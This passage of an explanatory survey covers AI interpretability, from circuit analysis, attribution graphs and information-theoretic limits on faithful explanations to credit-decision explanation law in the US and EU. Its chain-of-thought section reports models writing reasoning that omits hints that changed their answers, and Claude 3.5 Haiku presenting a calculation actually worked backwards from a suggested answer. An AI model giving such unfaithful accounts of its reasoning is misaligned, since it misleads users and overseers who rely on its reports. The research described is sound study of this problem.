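As the networks' two middle layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of accounts per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first account, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first account. The circuit-first counts are too low, because in this experiment the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. The accounts in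 each count all describe the same network, whereas a Rashomon set contains different models.

Some of the accounts differ less than one might expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, and several differ in the threshold that separates "yes" from "no" in a neuron's activity. With the threshold at 0.777, one neuron signals that at least one of its two inputs is on. With the threshold at 0.987, the same neuron signals that the first input is on and the second is off. The neuron's activity is identical in both readings, but the researchers still count the readings as incompatible because they attribute different steps to the network.

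The tasks were also very simple. Two yes-or-no inputs give only 16 pairs to swap between, so few tests could rule out a wrong account. The number of accounts fell when a network had to learn several operations at once, although the decline levelled off after four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers could search only the last few layers, and they found 3,209 working circuits there. Nobody can run a complete search on a language model, so these results do not show how many rival accounts a large network has. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why.

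### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues also found several accounts in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logical operation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same French laboratory, treats such findings as a warning to the whole field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the number that would succeed by chance.

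The paper tests probing, a common method in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property from a network's internal values. If the classifier succeeds, they may conclude that the network has learned to represent that property. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing.

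Some findings still held after the comparison. The middle layers of BERT contained more information about parts of speech than random layers did, and the last layers of another small model contained more about where places are on a map.

To run this test, researchers apply the same method to *B* random networks and count how many give a result at least as strong as the real network's. They then calculate

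*p* = (1 + that number) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. This estimates how often the method would produce such a finding when there is nothing to find. An analyst needs this estimate, among other things, to decide how confident to be in the finding.

The comparison cannot choose between two accounts of a trained network. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating interpretability as statistical inference. Researchers would state which questions an account must answer, which accounts they are willing to consider, and how they measure a wrong answer. For an account *e*,

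error(*e*) = average over the questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures the difference between two answers. The problem is identifiable if exactly one of the accounts has the lowest error.

The paper's example is a network with two internal neurons, A and B. Both copy the network's single yes-or-no input, and the output is yes if either neuron is on. Judged only by the network's output for each input, the accounts that use A alone, B alone or both are all correct. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the account with both, but no preference for simplicity can decide between A and B, because the two neurons are interchangeable.

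Researchers can break the tie by also testing what happens when they switch on one neuron while the input is no. The real network then outputs yes, whichever neuron they choose. The account with A alone wrongly predicts that switching on B has no effect, and the account with B alone wrongly predicts the same for A, so only the account with both neurons fits the evidence.

Further experiments can therefore rule out some accounts, but in a large network nobody knows which experiments will do so. The paper recommends that, until someone finds them, researchers report every account that fits ("either pathway is enough") instead of choosing one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a circuit also depends on the inputs researchers happen to sample and on their cut-off for including a component, yet they seldom report how much the circuit would change if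 these were different.

### Tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits from earlier research. Two were in networks that researchers had built from written programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were in small trained language models. One of these circuits continues repeated sequences such as "ABABA", and another predicts variable names in code documentation. The last two are in GPT-2 small. One completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

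The researchers set three strict tests:

- equivalence: on a random example, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the full model as the model is to outperform the circuit;
- independence: after the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the network has no statistical relationship to the full model's performance;
- minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary connections.

The two artificial circuits passed all three tests. The circuit for repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for code passed only the minimality test, and the two in GPT-2 passed none. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the circuit that handles years without making it less faithful. A pass is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a clear fault, and Shi and colleagues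 did not measure how often a faulty circuit would pass.

Both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90 per cent as many connections as the whole model, so their performance was clearly not due to chance. Many claims about circuits may be similar, with good evidence that the circuit matters but much weaker evidence that it is the complete mechanism.

Researchers also commonly test a circuit by removing it and measuring the damage, but the result depends on what they put in its place. They can set the missing values to zero or take them from a similar sentence, such as one with 1901 in place of 1973. With values from a similar sentence, removing only the circuit from GPT-2 did more damage than removing everything. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

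### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied a more automatic method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for the layers that contain them. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable idea.

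The researchers then choose one prompt, calculate how the active features affect one another and the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of connections. Deleting the least influential parts typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

The substitute may not work in the same way as the original. For a smaller model, the best substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though these excluded the easiest cases. When the researchers draw a graph, they add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and the steps that produce the output may still differ from those in the original. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening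 in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised "Austin" would not be expected to answer "Sacramento". But the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so looking up the state is only part of the mechanism. The researchers found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they studied.

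Some tests succeed only in part. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another computes its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the final 9 should then have produced a number ending in 2, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

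Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they describe in detail are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also leave largely unexplained how the network uses attention, which moves information between positions in the text. They include the information that attention moves but not why it moves.

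The estimate of a quarter applies to a 2024 model and the tools of early 2025, so it does not measure what researchers can do with current models. People outside Anthropic can now use the open library *circuit-tracer* to draw such graphs for other models, if someone has already trained the substitute layers, and to check the results by changing internal features.

Work from 2026 raised similar doubts about models that do their intermediate reasoning in internal values instead of words. A later version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites findings that these intermediate steps often do not cause the answers, which undermines earlier explanations of how such models work.

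### Reasoning that a language model writes out

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, but this written explanation may not match the computation behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written calculation led to those instead.

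Other experiments test written reasoning without looking inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent.

Newer figures vary widely. In tests of 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The figures also depend on the scoring method. In 2026, three methods gave overall shares of faithful reasoning of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, two of the methods differed by 43 percentage points. The more lenient method accepted 883 texts that the stricter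 one rejected, while the stricter one accepted only two that the lenient one rejected. This pattern suggests that the methods use different criteria for what counts as acknowledging a hint, a difference that a larger sample would not resolve.

In an experiment with 11 leading models and more than 9,000 cases, the models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but reported noticing them when asked. When the researchers required them to report hints, the models also reported some that did not exist. A model's report of a hint is poor evidence that the hint affected its answer if the model would have reported one anyway.

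Current commercial models are harder to test because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their models' reasoning. In 2026 tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones. This may be partly because a model with a correct hint could have reached the same answer without it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that such experiments mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones, when any short text must be incomplete. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava also found that models mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to write longer reasoning texts.

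The rest of a model's written reasoning may be accurate even if it omits a hint that changed the answer, but it doesn't explain why the answer changed. The written reasoning can still affect the answer. When researchers inserted invented passages into the reasoning of three models, the answers reliably changed. The text can therefore be one cause of an answer while leaving out another.

### Whether one account can be the true one

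Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that research on circuits can aim for more than a plausible story. In their view, a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, made up of the things it represents and the computations it performs on them. They call the ideal statement of this explanation the ur-explanation, argue that it is unique, and use it as the standard for explanatory faithfulness.

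They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. A causal account describes how each step produces the next, so it predicts what will happen if someone changes a step. An account is falsifiable if an experiment could prove it wrong. The account of the Dallas prompt meets both conditions, because the model still answering "Austin" after the researchers replaced Texas with California would have counted against it. A saliency map makes no comparable prediction about the network's internal values.

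Falsifiability offers limited protection if thousands of rival accounts survive the same tests. A researcher who stopped after finding one of the 45,543 accounts of the XOR network would have an explanation that had passed every check, but little reason to think it was the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open that there is a true account, but points out that finding it requires evidence that rules out the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed choosing between accounts by simplicity and other virtues of good explanations, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity did not narrow the accounts to one.

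Defenders can reply that several accounts may all be true because they describe different levels. The lender's counting network adds five numbers and compares the total with 3. It also counts how many conditions an applicant meets and selects people who meet most of them. These descriptions roughly correspond to Marr's levels of implementation, algorithm and purpose. Accounts at a single level can also be compatible, as with two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make the same predictions.

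This reply resolves only part of the problem, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts of the same behaviour at the same level. A network that only counts conditions does not also search trios. But some conflicts arise because an account claims too much. In the network with neurons A and B, either neuron alone is enough to produce the output, so an account that calls A the whole mechanism is false. Similarly, a neuron that adds two yes-or-no inputs can have the value 0, 1 or 2. Readers can interpret it as signalling "at least one" if they set the threshold at 1, or "both" if they set it at 2, and both readings are correct but incomplete.

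Some researchers would accept any account that helps people predict and control the model, rather than search for a unique one. This makes sense for an engineer who can check whether a repair worked, but it is riskier for someone who wants to know whether a lender refused people for acceptable reasons. A network could have one pathway that triggers a refusal based on debts and another based on age. For applicants who activate both, an account that mentioned only debts would predict every refusal correctly but miss the discrimination.

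Even a unique account might be too complicated for people to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that perform well on new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and think the search for mechanisms is hopeless without it.

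## Mathematical limits on short and faithful explanations

Whether people could follow a complete account of a large network depends partly on how long the account must be. Information theory sets limits on how much a description can be shortened, so we can partly answer this question without examining any particular network.

### Complexity and perplexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of "01" repeated a million times. The text has two million characters, but a one-line program can print it. Two million coin tosses written as 0s and 1s almost certainly can't be printed by a much shorter program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10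 bits.

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written C(*y*|*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces the output *y* from the input *x*. If the task is to copy the input, that program is very short, however long the input is. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so there may be a short description that no one can find, much as short sufficient reasons can be too hard to find.

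Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the right output. Suzuki and Wang define it as 1/*Q*(*y*|*x*), where *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to *y*. In the breakfast example, "toast" had a probability of 40 per cent and "kippers" 3 per cent, so their perplexities are 2.5 and about 33. Their base-2 logarithms, or log perplexities, are 1.3 and 5.1 bits, and these can be added up over a longer text. If a model gives each of 1,000 correct tokens a probability of 1/16, the text's log perplexity is 4,000 bits.

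### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output to any desired precision.

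If ℓ is the length of such an explanation in bits, and E means the average over inputs and their correct outputs, the theorem is

E[−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(*y*|*x*)] + *c*

The first term is the expected log perplexity. The constant *c*, which may be negative, depends on the programming language and the interpreter but not on the AI. The same inequality holds for each single input and output.

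Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's log perplexity for it is 4,000. Ignoring the constant, the explanation needs about 6,000 bits, or 5,975 after allowing for the logarithmic term. If a better model had a log perplexity of 1,000, a completely faithful explanation of it would need about 9,000 bits.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints the correct output. The explanation gives the probability of every possible output, so the program can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per output, each as wide as that output's probability. A binary fraction then identifies the correct segment. If "kippers" has the segment from 0.65 to 0.68, the six digits 101010 are enough, because every binary fraction that starts with them lies between 0.656 and 0.672. "Toast", with the segment from 0 to 0.40, needs only the two digits 00. In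 general, the number of digits is close to the log perplexity.

The explanation, these digits and a fixed decoding program together reproduce the output, so by definition their total length is at least the output's complexity. The logarithmic term is the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

### How strong the limit is in practice

The limit depends on the gap between complexity and log perplexity, which can be small even in a complex environment. For example, ten thousand tosses of a fair coin have a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but the best possible model also has a log perplexity of 10,000 bits. "Each toss is equally likely to be heads or tails" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that model. "Good performance" in the theorem therefore has to mean low absolute perplexity, which even a perfect model cannot achieve if the outputs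 are random.

Suzuki and Wang prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large, using an environment with a single correct output that has no short description. Suppose the only correct answer is a particular string of 10,000 random-looking digits. A model that reliably gives it has almost no perplexity, but any complete explanation of the model must contain the string in some form.

They intend the limit to apply to chatbots and image generators, but they do not calculate it for either. They say there is little hope of computing the complexity term in practice. To argue that the term is large enough to matter, they point out that nobody managed to generate good text before large language models, so a short program for doing it probably does not exist. They describe this as a hypothesis that calculation cannot confirm.

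The Fundamental Quadrilemma limits explanations of a single chatbot reply less than its name suggests. A program can always print a reply by containing its text, so the reply's complexity is at most about its own length. The theorem therefore cannot require an explanation much longer than the reply, and anyone who can read a 300-word reply can read an explanation of that length. The 6,000 bits in the example above equal about 850 characters of plain English, which take less than a minute to read.

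The gap can be larger for an image, since a million pixels at 24 bits each take up 24 million bits before compression. But many different pictures would suit the prompt "a dog on a beach", and a model that spreads its probability over all of them has a high log perplexity for any one, which reduces the gap again.

The limit can be much larger for an explanation of the whole model. Suppose a model has memorised a million random seven-digit telephone numbers. A complete explanation of one answer fits on a line. If an analyst treats all million questions as one long input, the answers together have a complexity of about 23 million bits. A complete explanation of the model must therefore include the equivalent of the whole directory, which would take about 50 hours to read at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume.

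The constant is a further weakness. Suzuki and Wang's proof subtracts several fixed lengths, including three times the length of the interpreter. An interpreter for a simple formal notation may be short, but one that understood ordinary English might need billions of bits, and the theorem would then place no constraint on outputs of realistic size. Human readers also bring a great deal of knowledge to an explanation, so "It gives the number listed in the 2020 directory" is complete for someone who has the directory. The constant stays fixed while environments can be arbitrarily complex, but nobody has shown that real tasks are complex enough to outweigh it.

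### From a long explanation to an uninterpretable one

The theorem sets a minimum length for explanations, and Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a necessary condition for interpretability. They argue that this condition also covers long explanations that can be easy to follow because they are regular, like "01" repeated a million times, since these always have a short equivalent, which the theorem would also rule out. But shortness is not sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanations as compressions that also help people understand, which the shortest program for an output need not do. An explanation that people can use may therefore have to be longer than the theorem's minimum.

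Suzuki and Wang compare models with human capacities to show that length matters. A fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, and the record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. These figures show that nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation, but not how long the shortest complete explanation is, because the weights may be a very wasteful description of what the model does. People also learn from textbooks that run to millions of bits, so if the shortest explanation were that long, it would be slow to read but not impossible.

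Complete faithfulness is so strict a standard that an explanation giving "kippers" a probability of 3 per cent fails if the model's figure is 3.01 per cent. Suzuki and Wang leave lesser degrees of faithfulness to future work, but slightly relaxing the standard would barely reduce the minimum length of an explanation. An explanation that assigns its own probabilities to outputs is itself a model, so the theorem applies to it. If it predicts the correct outputs almost as well as the original model does, its length has almost the same lower limit.

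An analyst can avoid the limit by explaining less. "The model looks up the name in a memorised list" is a short, true and useful account of the telephone model, although it predicts none of the numbers. Suzuki and Wang recommend explanations of this kind, which cover only the behaviour that matters for an application. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and warn that an explanation at maximum precision would capture a lot of noise.

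Suzuki and Wang go too far when they infer that policy should assume explanations are never completely faithful. The lender's model has a completely faithful one-sentence explanation, which is consistent with the theorem because a yes-or-no decision has very little complexity.

### Complex models and short rules

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) starts from the complexity of the model rather than that of its task. Its complexity gap theorem covers explanations that, like surrogate models, give an output for every input. If the shortest program for such an explanation is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed amount, the explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. This is close to true by definition, because an explanation that never differed from the model would be the same function, and its program would also be a program for the model.

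This result makes Rudin's informal argument exact. It also fixes the argument's weakest step, because Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a function, not of a particular procedure for computing it. But nobody has a general way to tell whether a large network computes a function with a short description.

Such functions are rare. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 2³², or about 4 billion, different approval rules. Only about 2 million programs have 20 bits or fewer, so they can describe at most one rule in 2,000. With more conditions, the share becomes negligible. But training does not pick functions at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks succeed on new data by learning regularities, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. The count therefore does not establish how many trained networks have short exact explanations.

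Rao also derives a trilemma for regulators: they cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations simple enough for people, and negligible error. Rao's theorem guarantees at least one disagreement between the explanation and the model, but not that disagreements are common, so whether the trilemma follows depends on how regulators measure error. Suppose the lender's model also refuses one application, identified by a random 20-digit number. An exact explanation has to include that number, which adds about 66 bits. Leaving it out makes the explanation wrong about only that application, an error that is serious for the applicant but negligible on average.

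Under Rao's theorem, an organisation could replace a complex model with a simple one, as Rudin recommends. But under Suzuki and Wang's theorem, a model with a short complete explanation has to predict worse wherever the gap is large.

### Local explanations cover less of a complex function

An explanation can also be shorter if it covers only inputs near a given one. Rao gives the simplest case, in which the model's output never changes faster than a known rate *L*. The output at one input is then within δ of the output at any other input no more than δ/*L* away. In the grades formula, the prediction changes by 0.77 for each point in Portuguese, so "The prediction is about 12.3" is right to within half a point for any student whose Portuguese grade is within 0.65 of 15. That statement is short and accurate for these students, but it explains hardly anything about how the model makes its prediction.

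A straight line can approximate a model's output near a given input, but how far it stays accurate depends on how sharply the function bends. Suppose the output follows the wave sin(*kx*), where a larger *k* means more frequent waves. Within a distance *r* of the point where it touches the curve, a tangent line is off by at most (*kr*)²/2. To keep this bound below 0.05, *r* can be about 0.32 if *k* is 1, but only 0.032 if *k* is 10. If the function varies this way in each of five features, raising *k* from 1 to 10 means an analyst needs roughly 100,000 times as many regions to cover the same inputs.

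*A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) connects this effect to a model's accuracy on new data. It bounds the model's test error by the sum of its training error, the error of its local explanations, and the complexity of the whole collection of explanations. The complexity term includes a factor that, with *m* training examples, is 1 if all the neighbourhoods are the same and can reach √*m* if none overlap. The guarantee is therefore better for a model that can be described well by a few explanations covering wide neighbourhoods. A complex model needs either narrow neighbourhoods or inaccurate explanations, and both weaken the guarantee, though a weak guarantee does not prove that the model will do badly.

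They measure the explanations' error by taking a real input and checking how well explanations made for nearby points predict the model's output there. The standard test instead checks the explanation made for a real input on altered copies of that input. Their approach makes the result less sensitive to strange model behaviour on inputs unlike any real data. LIME is sensitive to such behaviour, which dishonest developers can exploit.

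A second result concerns methods that fit each local explanation to a fixed set of real records. If the neighbourhoods are narrow, each contains few records, and an explanation may match those few by chance and fail on the next applicant. Nagarajan and Li tested this with neural networks on several standard prediction tasks. As neighbourhoods widened, the gap between the explanations' errors on old and new data generally shrank, but very wide neighbourhoods made the explanations less accurate. At reasonable widths, the overlap factor grew only as about *m*^0.2, which is about 6 for 10,000 examples, compared with a maximum of 100. The tasks had few features, and Nagarajan and Li report that their limits become too large to be useful for tasks with many.

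An accurate linear explanation describes what a small change to the input would do within its neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP score need not do this. But doubling an applicant's income may be too large a change to stay within the linear explanation's neighbourhood.

### Proving what a model does

Researchers can try to prove one important fact about a model, such as a minimum accuracy, instead of shortening a complete description of it. Formal proof already works for some ordinary software. According to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross was on a team that verified encryption code used for secure web connections. Unlike that code, which people wrote, a trained network carries out steps that nobody designed.

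Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network had to pick the largest of several numbers. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A shorter proof uses an account of how the network works to cover many inputs at once.

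Suppose a larger version of the loan model uses 100 conditions and approves anyone who meets at least 60. Trying every combination would take more than 10³⁰ runs. An analyst who can establish from the weights that the model only counts how many conditions an applicant meets has to check just 101 possible totals.

A trained network would be less tidy. Suppose its 100 weights are spread evenly between 0.99 and 1.01, and it approves anyone whose total is above 59.5. A very short proof might use only the smallest and largest weights. Based on those two weights alone, the total for someone who meets 60 conditions could be as low as 60 × 0.99, or 59.4, so the proof guarantees approval only for people who meet at least 61. A longer proof that adds up the 60 smallest weights shows that anyone who meets 60 conditions has a total of at least about 59.8, which guarantees approval.

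Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network and tended to guarantee less, while more faithful accounts of the network gave better guarantees. They identified small, patternless errors as a main obstacle. In a real network these errors may largely cancel out, but a short proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all have the same sign. A hundred errors of 1 unit with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100.

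These networks were very simple, with one layer and none of the usual blocks that process each position separately. The researchers could not shorten the proof much for the part of the network that determines what information it copies to the output. They also report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The method may be more useful for testing explanations that researchers already have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. If an explanation leads to a short proof and a high guaranteed minimum, that is evidence that the explanation is simple and accurate.

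Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases might avoid the problem of accumulated errors. The research group ARC is pursuing a related idea. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes explanations that need not be proofs, which means giving up the certainty that made proof attractive. It also proposes a way to measure the quality of these explanations and links to a draft that applies the approach to the same task.

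A proof makes its conclusion certain, but that conclusion may not explain what people wanted to know. Running the original five-condition model on all 32 combinations proves exactly whom it approves, but does not show which steps lead to a decision. A short proof that relies on the weights shows more about those steps, but it may guarantee only 60 per cent accuracy for a network that is nearly always right, which leaves much of the network's success unexplained.

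## What the law requires an explanation to establish

Laws specify what an organisation must explain and to whom, but they are much vaguer about how certain the organisation must be that the explanation is right.

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must name every factor that was a principal reason.

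The notice can otherwise be very brief. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. The official interpretation also does not require that the applicant be able to act on a reason, although *Explanation Quality, Counterfactual Alternatives, and Prototypes*, a textbook chapter, claims that a reason is not specific enough otherwise.

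The interpretation also allows more than one way to select the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can disagree, for example if the five-condition lender refuses someone with missed payments, no savings and a new address. If 80 per cent of all applicants have savings and 60 per cent have a settled address, the first method ranks her lack of savings above her new address. If 50 per cent of those who only just passed have savings and 70 per cent have a settled address, the second method reverses the order, and either ranking would be acceptable.

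For a scorecard that adds up points, the first method gives the same numbers as SHAP with all applicants as the reference inputs. A lender might therefore argue that SHAP extends an accepted method to complex models. The interpretation allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. But both methods need a separate number of points for each factor, which a neural network does not have, so neither can produce results to compare with SHAP's.

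Some post hoc reasons would clearly break the rules. A lender may not cite a factor its system did not score, but one version of SHAP gave a score to body mass index in a model that did not use it. Surrogates can also leave out real reasons. Suppose an applicant's only strengths are a regular income and some savings. The surrogate that ignores savings and address would give her debts and missed payments as the reasons for refusal, although the real model would also have approved her with a settled address.

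In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. A note added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

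The circular did not specify how to validate an explanation or how close the approximation must be. A lender that has the model can establish with certainty that the model uses a factor, and can rerun it to see whether changing that factor would reverse the refusal. It is harder to validate whether the factor was a *principal* reason, because that depends on how the lender measures importance.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency would not rely on the documents during its review. The circular had interpreted existing law, so withdrawing it did not repeal the Act, the regulation or the official interpretation. Lenders must still give applicants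 accurate reasons, and a court could decide for itself that an unvalidated approximation is not accurate enough.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, she received information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet also said that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest.

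The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she could understand, so that she could contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the computation is enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. A simple rule such as "approve anyone who meets at least three conditions" would probably be acceptable, because the Court objected to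 complexity rather than to formulas as such.

The Court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is only an option for the national court in a case of this kind, but it matters because such statements are unusually easy to check. If a lender refuses an applicant who has a regular income and low debts but no savings, it can rerun its model with savings added and say with certainty whether the model would have approved her, without understanding the model's internal steps.

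This option is in some tension with the words "actually applied", because the rerun does not show whether the lender's program counts conditions or searches groups of three. The statement about savings is also only one of three true statements, since a settled address or a year without missed payments would have been enough too. A company could mention whichever change sounds most reasonable and still tell the truth.

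The Austrian court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the decision was based on the explanation. The Court of Justice required the explanation to be true but did not add that she must be able to verify it herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. In some cases, therefore, only the authority or court will be able to check the explanation.

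### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them, called deployers. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, except those used to detect financial fraud.

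Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right covers decisions in which a human takes part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made entirely by machine. But explaining a system's *role* may require less than explaining its output. A bank could arguably comply by saying that an officer refused the loan mainly because of a low score, without explaining why the score was low. Neither article sets a measure of faithfulness.

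An amendment in July 2026 postponed Article 13 of the AI Act. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on the Act's wording that article has applied since 2 August 2026.

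However, Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. A customer refused credit because of an existing model will therefore probably have to rely on the GDPR for now.

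### NIST's four principles

NIST published voluntary guidance in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- meaningful: the intended audience can understand them;
- explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process;
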